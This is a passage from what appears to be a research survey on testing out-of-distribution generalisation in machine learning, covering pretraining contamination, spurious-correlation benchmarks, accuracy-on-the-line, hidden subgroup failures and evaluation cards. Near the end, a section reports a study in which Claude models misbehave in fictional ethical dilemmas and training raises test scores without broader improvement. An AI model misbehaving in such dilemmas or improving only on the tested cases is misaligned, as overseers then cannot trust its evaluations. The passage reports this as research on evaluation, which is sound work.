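Another experiment varied the amount of a second type of story in the pretraining data. Pretraining included problems of every length in the first type, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in the second. Reinforcement learning then used both types equally, at all lengths. When the second type made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to that type. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. A researcher without access to the pretraining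 data could not tell 0.1% from 1%, and might draw opposite conclusions about reinforcement learning from two models that differed only in this.

Zhang and colleagues also added a mid-training stage, with data close to the range used for reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

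Kwon and colleagues used an even simpler setting to test when in-context learning works outside the pretraining distribution. In one experiment, a prompt contains points from an unknown curve, and a GPT-2 model predicts the next value. The curves are built from three waves, cos(πx), cos(2πx) and cos(3πx). A model pretrained only on multiples of the first wave did worse as the test curves moved away from that wave. A model pretrained on multiples of each wave separately made almost no errors on mixtures of all three, although its pretraining data contained no mixtures.

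They prove a corresponding result for linear regression with a simplified transformer. Each task is a vector w, and the output for an input x is w·x plus noise. When all the pretraining tasks lie in one subspace (a line or plane of possible vectors), the test error depends on the angle θ between that subspace and the new task's subspace. When the pretraining tasks come from two perpendicular subspaces, the error can get arbitrarily close to the noise level with long enough prompts, at every angle between the two.

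The trained model in effect projects each new task onto the directions from pretraining. In a noise-free case with a single training direction and very long prompts, the projection of a test task at angle θ to that direction keeps a component proportional to cos θ and loses one proportional to sin θ. The model therefore misses sin² θ of the variation in the output, which is half at 45 degrees. If pretraining includes both directions, the projection loses nothing.

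Tasks at an intermediate angle lie outside the support of the pretraining distribution, so a partition rule would classify them as unseen. Yet the model handles them because they are combinations of familiar directions. Even if we know f_pretrain fully, we can't tell from it how far a test example is from what the model can already do.

### Rebuilding the separation in web data

Researchers who can't choose the pretraining data can sometimes search it. This is easy for a corpus as small as BabyLM. Misra and Mahowald found four of their test phrases in it and discarded them. But exact matching misses paraphrases, and even a search for near-duplicates can miss thousands of examples of the same kind.

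*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024; ICLR 2025) distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contain a copy or near-copy of a test example, from domain contamination, where they contain other examples of the same kind. For instance, if a test measures whether a model trained on photographs can recognise drawings, domain contamination means that the training data included other drawings.

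CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions from the web, did unusually well on sketches, paintings and clip art, which researchers group together as renditions. Many studies treated this as generalisation from photographs, as it would have been for a model trained on ImageNet. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and others removed images very similar to the test sets from CLIP's training data and found that it still did well. The group later found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 11 million, were renditions.

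To remove the whole domain, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from LAION-200M, a deduplicated collection of about 200 million captioned web images. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the image preserved fine texture. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images to sort the rest of the collection, and set the thresholds so that, on a validation set, 98% of the images accepted for a domain belonged to it. These strict thresholds put almost two-thirds of the collection in the ambiguous group, leaving 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. Such images had made up at least 5% of several sets.

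They then trained CLIP models from scratch on four collections of 57 million images each:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The random sample contained an estimated 8% to 14% renditions. When the model was trained only on natural images, its accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while its accuracy on natural images rose slightly. Since the two training collections are the same size and the model design is the same, this is strong evidence that CLIP's success with renditions came mostly from having seen renditions in training. The natural-only model scored 22.0% on the uncleaned test sets, so contamination in those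 sets had made the drop look smaller.

The separation is still imperfect. On a separate set of labelled images, 95% of those the classifier accepted as natural were natural. With an error rate of 2% to 5%, 1 to 3 million of the 57 million images would be ambiguous or renditions. If some of these helped the model, the true effect of removing renditions is larger than the table shows.

This method needs an open corpus, a domain that people can label consistently and the computing power to train new models. It therefore can't show what a closed model learned from its own data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect larger models to behave the same way, because the relative drop was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images. They tested only one domain boundary, though, and a less visible one would be harder to classify.

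### Defining the shift by the model

Some researchers have stopped trying to recover f_pretrain. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench* (unrelated to Ye and colleagues' OoD-Bench), argue that the usual definitions fail for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Most developers of these models don't release the training data. Holding out an object category doesn't work either, because web captions cover an open-ended range of categories, and nobody can verify that one is missing.

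Lin and colleagues instead call an example out-of-distribution if training is likely to have connected the image and the words only weakly. This covers objects that are marginal to a scene, such as a cup in the corner of a street photograph, and objects in an unusual form. To find them, they use the pointwise mutual information between an image x and a description c:

PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))]

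PMI is zero if the image and the description occur together as often as they would by chance, and high if each makes the other much more likely. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a secret corpus, so Lin and colleagues estimate PMI from the scores of models that, like CLIP, learned to match images with text. Objects that all the scoring models flag as out-of-distribution go into a hard set, and objects that only some of them flag go into a simpler one. After human checks and random reduction, the benchmark has 18,000 hard and 22,000 simpler yes-or-no questions. The ten vision-language models tested did noticeably worse on these questions than on ordinary examples.

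The procedure lets researchers choose test examples without the training data, but it changes the meaning of "out-of-distribution". In Hupkes and colleagues' terms, it defines f_test and leaves f_pretrain unknown. For example, a cup in the corner of a photograph may be extremely common in the training images but absent from their captions. Lin and colleagues report that examples their method selects from training data are statistically equivalent to those in the benchmark, which suggests that such cases occur in training.

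OODBench is therefore closer to the model-based difficulty splits in the previous section than to a split with a known shift. As in those splits, the selection itself probably causes some of the drop in accuracy. OODBench is useful for finding weaknesses that matter in practice, such as a driving system overlooking an object at the edge of the scene, but it gives much less evidence about whether a model can generalise beyond its training data.

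Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, also define the shift by the model, but first test their measure in a case where they probably know f_pretrain. They trained a GPT-2 model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and then added typing errors to the test stories. Here τ is the share of words with an error, which should be zero throughout training. The model read text one character at a time, so an error could not change how the text was divided into tokens. The original stories are expected to contain no errors because of how they were produced, but the corpus is small and simple enough for anyone to check.

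They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Unfamiliar input should require more features or leave more of the activity unexplained. As the share of misspelled words rose from none to all, the number of active features in one layer grew almost steadily, by nearly 30%.

Suresh and colleagues propose using such measurements to decide whether an input is out-of-distribution for a particular model. The controlled experiment supports this, but an error makes a word harder to read as well as unfamiliar, and either effect could activate extra features. Training a second model on stories with errors would help separate the two effects. If that model's feature count still rose with the number of errors, the measure would be detecting damaged text and not just novelty.

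The researchers also tested larger models. With errors in 5% of the words of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The number of active features in Llama also rose. But these models learned from web text, which contains many typing errors, so the researchers could only assume a distribution shift here, whereas they had created one deliberately in TinyStories.

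## When a split does not test what it was meant to test

An experimenter can control the data at every stage and still draw the wrong conclusion from a split. Any shift meets the formal definition, even if it doesn't test the model's weakness or if it changes three properties when the experimenter wanted to change one. The most thorough work on this problem is on benchmarks for spurious correlations, many of which reward the shortcuts that researchers wanted to expose.

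### Shifts that leave a shortcut intact

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on the tube. Testing such a model at a second hospital changes the scanners and the patients, but if many of the positive X-rays there also show tubes, the model still scores well. To expose the problem, the test set needs patients with collapsed lungs who do not have a tube yet.

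Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call a benchmark misspecified if its shift doesn't make spurious correlations harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that the spurious correlation must reverse in the test data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

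A toy calculation shows how weak is weak enough. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and a classifier sees two features. In training, each feature equals y plus independent noise with a standard normal distribution. In the test data, the core feature behaves as before, but the shortcut equals b·y plus noise. If b is 1, nothing has changed; if b is 0, the shortcut is useless; and if b is −1, it points the wrong way. The best classifier on the training distribution adds the two features and predicts the sign of the sum, which gives

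training accuracy = Φ(√2) = 92%

test accuracy = Φ((1 + b) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A classifier that uses only the core feature scores Φ(1) = 84% on both.

| Strength of the shortcut in the test data (b) | Test accuracy using both features | Test accuracy using the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 89% | 84% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
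| 0 | 76% | 84% |
| −1 | 50% | 84% |

Relying on the shortcut does not hurt performance until the shortcut has lost about 59% of its strength. At b = 0.7 the data have clearly shifted, yet the classifier that uses the shortcut still does better on the test.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a full reversal, in which colour matches the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. At p = 0.98, ordinary training gave nearly 99% accuracy on the training distribution and 14% on the test. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

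### Accuracy on the line and its two readings

Most existing benchmarks seem to resemble the upper rows of the table. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared in-distribution and o.o.d. accuracy across more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. It plotted Φ⁻¹ of each accuracy, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many shifts the models fell almost exactly on a straight line.

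| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with fog added | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Images from later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

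The models still lost accuracy under these shifts, but by a predictable amount. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line. Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital.

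Many researchers took the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If they were common, some of the models with the best in-distribution scores should get those scores by using shortcuts and do badly on shifted data. On this view, improving in-distribution accuracy is also a good way to improve robustness.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues reach a different conclusion from the same pattern. They show that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions. The toy calculation shows why, if we compare classifiers that give the shortcut different weights. If b is 0.7, more weight mostly raises accuracy on both distributions, so the points rise together. If b is −1, any change in weight that raises training accuracy lowers test accuracy, so the line slopes downwards. The researchers audited data sets from two benchmark collections, *WILDS*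 and DomainBed, and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They conclude that these data sets are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

The audit undermines the inference that shortcuts are harmless, but it doesn't show that harmful ones are common. A rising line means only that whatever the models learned remained useful on that test set. Benchmark data sets are not a representative sample of the places where people use models, so researchers can't use them to estimate how often shortcuts fail in practice.

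Whether a split is misspecified also depends on its purpose. FMoW is a sensible test of whether a satellite classifier will still work in a few years. Lynch and colleagues point out that its labels are distributed differently in African and non-African regions, but that the test images differ mainly by being several years newer and don't reverse this correlation. A user who expects the correlation to last may want a model that exploits it. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) notes that when such associations stay stable under the actual shift, methods designed to ignore them often do worse than ordinary training.

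The choice of shift can determine which training method performs better. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared invariant risk minimisation with ordinary training on nine text classification tasks with planted shortcuts. Invariant risk minimisation is designed to learn features whose relation to the label is the same in several training environments. Its in-distribution accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training on all nine tasks, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but when the researchers reversed the shortcuts in the test data, its accuracy was higher on all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

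### When the line slopes the other way

Whether a benchmark shows accuracy on the line also depends on which models the researchers plot. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals usually went with lower accuracy on the new one. They then trained 24,000 more classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. The pattern was much clearer with these classifiers, as accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the familiar ones, then fell.

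When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because the models had similar in-distribution accuracy but widely varying o.o.d. accuracy. They suggest that earlier studies missed inverse correlations because those studies compared many architectures but few models from different points in training. An audit could miss them for the same reason.

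An inverse line can have causes other than shortcuts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that models that memorise wrongly labelled training examples can also produce one if the data contain many irrelevant features. Accuracy on the line also failed under the tabular shifts in Liu and colleagues' study, where p(y | x) had changed. Its failure is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a split to be a good test for spurious correlations.

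Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, propose a more direct check. They require that ordinary training do much worse on some groups than on others, that different methods receive different scores, and that benchmarks of similar difficulty rank the methods similarly. To measure the relevant difficulty, they train one model normally (M_ERM) and one with extra weight on small groups (M_RW), and compare how probable each makes the correct labels of the worst test group:

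K = log [ P(labels | inputs, M_RW) / P(labels | inputs, M_ERM) ]

K is high if discouraging the shortcut helps and near zero if it makes no difference. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.01 for ImageNetBG, a test with changed image backgrounds. ImageNetBG met none of the three requirements, and MultiNLI (the MNLI corpus) did not meet the third.

K also helps explain why the best method on Waterbirds in earlier results from Yang and colleagues was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied surroundings. K for NICO++ is −0.47, so spurious correlation is not the main source of its difficulty. Both benchmarks can be sound while measuring different things. Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the benchmark whose K is closest to that of their own problem. This requires group labels, and they found that K becomes less reliable when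 those labels contain errors.

To find better tests, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that break a correlation without any action by an experimenter.

### Failures hidden in an average

Even a test set that shows accuracy on the line may contain many examples that don't. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them:

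1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same training data, and measure each model's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which o.o.d. test examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size S on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.
4. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

For the search, each test example j gets a weight s_j between 0 and 1, and an optimiser minimises

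corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(s)) + λ (S − Σ s_j)²

The first term is the correlation across models, computed after the same Φ⁻¹ transformation, and the second keeps the subset near the chosen size. In terms of partition rules, τ is the pattern of right and wrong answers that a large set of models gives on an example.

The table shows the largest subset that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

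| Data set | Full test set | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
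| PACS (photographs to sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset. A hospital that chose the model with the best overall score could therefore get one that does worse on most of its images.

Examples chosen for failure may not be a fair test. With only two models, the method would prove nothing. If model A classifies 80 of 100 examples correctly and model B classifies 70, B still scores higher on any subset of examples that only B got right. Using separate models for the final check answers this objection well. The inverse correlation persisted, though its strength changed, even when the search and the check used different families of networks. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, so the result doesn't come from subsampling alone.

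The cause of the failures is less certain. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that the subsets aren't just hard or noisy examples, because the most frequently misclassified examples show a correlation near zero. But wrong labels could still contribute. A better model is more likely to give the true answer for a mislabelled test image and be marked wrong, which produces an inverse correlation. The same happens if the new hospital applies a label differently, so that p(y | x) has changed. Having specialists relabel a sample of the subset would help separate these explanations from reliance on shortcuts.

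It is also not always clear what the selected examples have in common. In the X-ray data, the subset differed from the full test set in patients' sex and race and in how often the images showed support devices or certain pleural conditions. Most of the other data sets lack such records, so the evidence for them is that subsets of different sizes overlap more than chance would predict. This shows that the search is consistent, but not that the examples share a meaningful property. Descriptions written by AI models, such as "motion blur", were not reliable.

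The subsets are also specific to models trained on the same data. Vision-language models that were not trained specifically for these tasks showed strong positive correlations on the subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness, because the in-distribution and selected examples may both be new to these models, or both familiar.

A correlation that improves a model's average performance can still make it misdiagnose patients in a particular group. Some researchers hold that such a correlation shouldn't count as spurious, which is defensible only if the overall error rate is all that matters. OODSelect subsets are useful for showing that a weakness exists and for testing whether a new method removes it. They give a badly biased estimate of how often a model fails, so a study should report results on both the subsets and the full test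 set.

### Properties that change together

Splitting data by one property usually changes the distribution of others too. In the kettle example, splitting the reviews by length more than doubled the share of complaints. In real reviews, length might also correlate with the product, the customer's age or the use of rare words, and any of these could cause a drop in accuracy.

*measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which two properties coincide completely. The researchers finetuned a language model to tell code from prose, using only Spanish code and English prose. Telling Spanish from English would therefore fit the training data equally well. To find out which distinction the model had learned, they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, and it classified them by language.

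Testing crossed combinations is the best way to separate two properties when the data contain them. If they are rare, the experimenter can at least adjust for the imbalance. Suppose a classifier trains on short reviews, 80% of them about kettles and 20% about cameras, while the long test reviews have the opposite mix:

| | Kettles | Cameras | Average with the actual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new short reviews | 92% | 84% | 90.4% |
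| Accuracy on long reviews | 90% | 82% | 83.6% |

The drop of 6.8 points looks like a serious problem with length. But within each product, long reviews cost only 2 points. With c as the product, the adjusted accuracy is

Σ_c p_train(c) · accuracy(long, c) = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 82% = 88.4%

The other 4.8 points come from the change in products. A weighting rule can build the same adjustment into the test set. If there are 100 long kettle reviews and 400 long camera reviews, keeping all the kettle reviews and a sixteenth of the camera reviews restores the 80/20 mix. But this leaves only 125 test reviews, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, larger than the effect of length. Controlling for several properties at once quickly uses up the data.

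Such adjustments cover only recorded properties. To check for other differences, an experimenter can match training and test examples on the known properties, then train a classifier to tell them apart. If it still succeeds, something else has changed. Summary measures can help identify the kind of change. Ye and colleagues use one number for new feature values and another for changed correlations with the label, and *NICO++* (2023) measures covariate and concept shift separately. By the latter paper's measures, the NICO++ data set has more covariate shift and less concept shift than eight others, so contradictory labels are a less likely explanation when a model fails on it.

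Some properties can't be separated even in principle. A longer review is more likely to include a rare word simply because it has more words. Joining familiar sentences, as Raunak and colleagues did with their translation data, increases length without adding new vocabulary, but it produces an unusual kind of text. In these cases, it is more accurate to say that a model fails on naturally occurring long reviews than that it fails because of length.

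### Inside and outside the training data

Many researchers describe o.o.d. tests as extrapolation, in contrast to interpolation between training examples. One precise definition uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A test point inside the hull counts as interpolation and one outside it as extrapolation.

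For a single property, the hull is the range from the smallest training value to the largest. With 50,000 training examples and no ties, a new example from the same distribution falls outside this range with probability 2/50,001, or about one in 25,000. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that interpolation, in the sense of a new example falling inside the hull, almost never happens for data with more than about 100 dimensions, such as images. It cites a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to lie inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2) / d training points, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

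By this definition, nearly every test image in a random split counts as extrapolation, although the training and test distributions are identical. The hull therefore can't be used to distinguish an o.o.d. test from an i.i.d. one. This problem doesn't rule out deliberate splits. A rule on length uses a single property chosen in advance, so it still puts every test review outside the training range.

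A test example can differ from the training data in the chosen property but resemble it in every way that affects the model's predictions. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) studied more than 700 tests of models that predict the properties of materials. Each test held out materials with a particular chemistry or structural symmetry, such as all compounds containing a given element. Most models, including simple ensembles of decision trees, did well on most of the tests.

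Li and colleagues then examined where the test materials lay in the space of features that represent them. In most tasks, the test materials fell in regions that the training data covered well. The tasks with poor results mainly involved materials outside those regions. Li and colleagues conclude that most such tests measure interpolation, here meaning prediction within well-covered regions rather than within a convex hull.

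The distinction affected their conclusions about scale. In the tasks with genuinely unfamiliar materials, more training data or longer training barely improved predictions and sometimes made them worse. A researcher who averaged over all the tasks could easily have missed this and recommended a larger data set.

One easy precaution is to include a simple baseline, such as copying the answer from the nearest training example. If the baseline does almost as well as the model under study, the split probably doesn't require much generalisation. Plotting accuracy against distance from the training data is more informative, but the distance depends on how the examples are represented, and a poor representation may omit the features that matter.

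### Tuning on the test distribution

Information about the test distribution can also reach a model when a researcher chooses its settings by their test scores. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on 500 test examples. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 74% by chance. In o.o.d. experiments, the researcher may also pick a setting that suits this particular shift and no other. On Camelyon17, models with the same in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital, so choosing by test score could turn an apparent failure into an apparent success.

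Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that studies of domain generalisation, in which a model trains on several domains and faces an unseen one, often didn't explain how they had chosen their settings. They compared three ways of doing it:

- **Training-domain validation:** hold out part of each training domain and choose the model with the best overall score. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
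- **Leave one domain out:** train repeatedly with a different training domain missing each time, and choose the settings that do best on the missing domains. This assumes that the test domain differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from each other.
- **Test-domain validation:** choose the model with the best score on held-out data from the test domain.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" rejects test-domain validation as a way to benchmark, because nobody has the test domain's labels in the problem the benchmark is meant to model. The paper argues that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings. It allows test-domain validation for incomplete methods if researchers disclose it and limit access to the test domain. In the paper's own experiments, each method could be evaluated on the test domain 20 times,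 once for each combination of settings, and only after a fixed amount of training.

To apply these rules, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of seven image data sets, and trained 45,900 networks with nine methods. With careful tuning, ordinary training matched the best specialised methods. It also beat the best earlier published averages on four data sets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%) and Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%). The comparison with published results is not entirely fair, because DomainBed used a larger network than most earlier work on PACS and VLCS. This problem does not affect the comparison among the nine methods.

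The result may still partly reflect the data sets. If shortcuts remain useful in most of them, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue, methods designed to avoid shortcuts offer little advantage there.

DomainBed also removed a more obvious leak from Rotated MNIST, which tests whether a model can recognise handwritten digits at a new angle. The usual version makes every domain by rotating the same 1,000 images, so each test image also appears in training at another angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz divided the images among the angles so that none appeared twice.

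In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that supervised pretraining can give a model information about the test domain before the experiment begins, as can choosing settings from a range that earlier researchers narrowed down using test results. They recommend using several test domains, which makes it harder for one choice of settings to suit them all by chance.

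Keysers and colleagues used a stricter procedure, tuning their models on a random split of CFQ and keeping the same settings for the splits with high compound divergence. They therefore could not favour settings that happened to suit those splits.

But strict separation has a drawback when a shift reverses a shortcut, because choosing the model with the best in-distribution accuracy tends to select the one that relies on the shortcut most. Teney and colleagues warn that focusing on in-distribution performance can eventually lower out-of-distribution performance. Leaving one domain out helps only if the shortcut's strength varies between the training domains. If it doesn't, the experimenter can't identify the right model from the training data alone, and needs either outside knowledge of which features to trust or a small amount of data from a third distribution, separate from both training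 and test.

### Tests that resemble the training cases

Researchers can keep the test examples out of training and tuning and still train on examples that are too similar to them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied how to make older versions of its Claude models behave better in fictional ethical dilemmas. When they trained a model on cases like those in the test, its test score improved, but separate audits of its behaviour showed no similar improvement. The model had apparently learned how to act in that type of scenario but little that applied to others.

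The partition rules f_train and f_test accepted nearly the same kind of case. Only the individual examples were new, so the test was close to an i.i.d. evaluation. In the same study, Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, then tested it on dilemmas that the model itself faced. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell almost to zero. Because the training cases put a person rather than the model in the difficult position, they differed more from the test cases, so this result is much better evidence that the training had generalised.

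Removing near-copies of the test dilemmas from the training data would not solve the problem, just as it did not for the sketches in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' work on CLIP. A useful second test has to be written differently, for example with a different format, setting and decision-maker.

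## Comparing results across generalisation studies

A researcher who wants evidence from several tests usually has to combine studies that split their data differently. Suppose two papers use the term "length generalisation" for their tests of a review classifier. One finetunes the classifier on reviews of up to 200 words, tests it on longer ones and reports a 5-point drop in accuracy. The other finetunes on reviews of up to 50 words, tests on reviews of more than 500 and reports a 12-point drop.

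If both studies state their splits formally, a reader can check that both split by length in words, that the second left a wide gap in length between its training and test reviews, and that both controlled only the finetuning and test data. The second model's larger drop is therefore not evidence that it is worse.

The rules don't show how large either shift is. Long reviews might be strings of short remarks, in which case the gap changes little, or they might come from professional reviewers with a different vocabulary. The rules also don't show how hard a split is. For example, Larson and Shah's film review split made training and test sentences almost perfectly distinguishable without lowering accuracy.

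The choice of metric can also make results differ. Suppose a model gets each word of an answer right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It gets a 10-word answer completely right 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and a 100-word answer completely right 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A study that counts only perfect answers would report a large drop in accuracy on long answers, while one that counts correct words would report about 99% accuracy at both lengths.

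### Evaluation cards and the GenBench review

Hupkes and colleagues propose that every paper include an evaluation card, a small table that classifies its generalisation experiments in five rows. Three rows record the shift's type, source and locus. The fourth records the kind of generalisation, which can be compositional, structural, cross-task, cross-lingual, cross-domain or robustness generalisation. The fifth records the motivation, which can be practical (whether the model will work in use), cognitive (whether it generalises like a person), intrinsic (whether it has learned the task as intended) or related to fairness.

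Each experiment has a symbol, which appears in every matching cell of the card. In the sample card, a triangle stands for an experiment that finetunes models on one language, tests them on another, and compares several pretrained models. The triangle therefore appears under two shift types and two loci.

Cards make it easier to find related experiments, but they are less detailed than the formalism. They have no row for the property or the partition rule, so the two length studies above could have identical cards.

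Hupkes and colleagues used the same categories to review the literature. The findings below are from their preprint, which covers 619 experiments in 449 papers. The journal version covers more. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for titles and abstracts containing forms of "generalise" or "generalisation", then removed papers that didn't test generalisation. One annotator labelled each paper and a second checked the labels.

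| Category | Findings |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical is by far the most common; fairness accounts for 3% |
| Kind of generalisation | More than 30% of studies are across domains; structural and cross-lingual studies are the rarest |
| Shift type | The vast majority are covariate shifts, with a relatively high number of assumed shifts |
| Shift source | Almost half are naturally occurring; 11% are fully generated |
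| Shift locus | Most are between training or finetuning data and test data |

The share of assumed shifts rose over the five years before the preprint. Hupkes and colleagues consider this a move in the wrong direction, and suspect the main cause is the use of huge pretraining corpora, many of them secret. The share of studies that test pretrained models directly, where most assumed shifts occur, also rose. A more encouraging trend is that a growing share of studies examine several stages at once.

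Covariate shift may not be as dominant as it looks, because the annotators usually assumed it when the domain changed, without checking whether p(y | x) had also changed. The search terms also affect the counts. The review probably misses some cross-lingual studies because they often use "transfer" instead of "generalisation".

The review also found that researchers test different kinds of generalisation on different kinds of data. Most compositional tests use fully generated data, but tests of robustness or of generalisation across languages or tasks rarely do. If models do worse on compositional tests than on cross-lingual ones, the artificial data may be part of the reason. More than 20% of the practically motivated studies used re-split or fully generated data, and Hupkes and colleagues question how much these studies reveal about models in use.

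GenBench made the cards compulsory in one of its own projects in 2024. It invited researchers to modify MMLU, the coding test HumanEval or SIQA, a test of social common sense, so that the questions differed more from a particular pretraining corpus. Participants could choose from three public corpora and search them with a shared tool. Each submission needed at least 200 examples, an evaluation card and an explanation of how the researchers had measured the shift. The explanation supplies information that the card lacks. Because the card was compulsory, the project is poor evidence of how many researchers elsewhere choose to include one.

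### Grading shifts by predictability

In an appendix to *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a paper about teaching models to infer rules from examples, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to measure the size of a shift. They divided BIG-bench tasks into training and test tasks at three levels, holding out 28 subtasks, 19 whole tasks or 7 whole categories of task. None of the held-out tasks shared a rule template with the training tasks, so a true/false partition rule would classify all of them as unseen.

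The three levels were graded by training a small neural network to predict Qwen3-4B's accuracy on familiar tasks, then measuring how well it predicted accuracy on held-out tasks. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explain.

| Held out | R² | Average error of the prediction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of familiar subtasks | 0.91 | 3.1 |
| Subtasks | 0.68 | 6.2 |
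| Tasks | 0.38 | 9.4 |
| Categories | 0.15 | 12.8 |

This puts the levels in a sensible order, and Wang and colleagues found that the abilities the tasks required also became less similar at each step. However, it measures how predictable a model's performance is, which can differ from how far apart two distributions are. For example, if a model failed every task in a very distant category, its accuracy there would be easy to predict. The grades are also specific to one model, and another model's performance might be unpredictable on different tasks.

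### One driving corpus split three ways

Another way to make results comparable is to keep the corpus, models and metrics the same and change only the splitting rule. Navarro and colleagues did this in their ControlledShifts benchmarks, published in August 2026. Each split divides about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

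Their characterisation function c, which computes the property, and splitting function f, which assigns the scenarios, produce three benchmarks:

- **BackgroundAgents** holds out the scenarios with the most background road users and deletes those road users before testing.
- **EgoSafeShift** holds out the scenarios most relevant to the car's safety.
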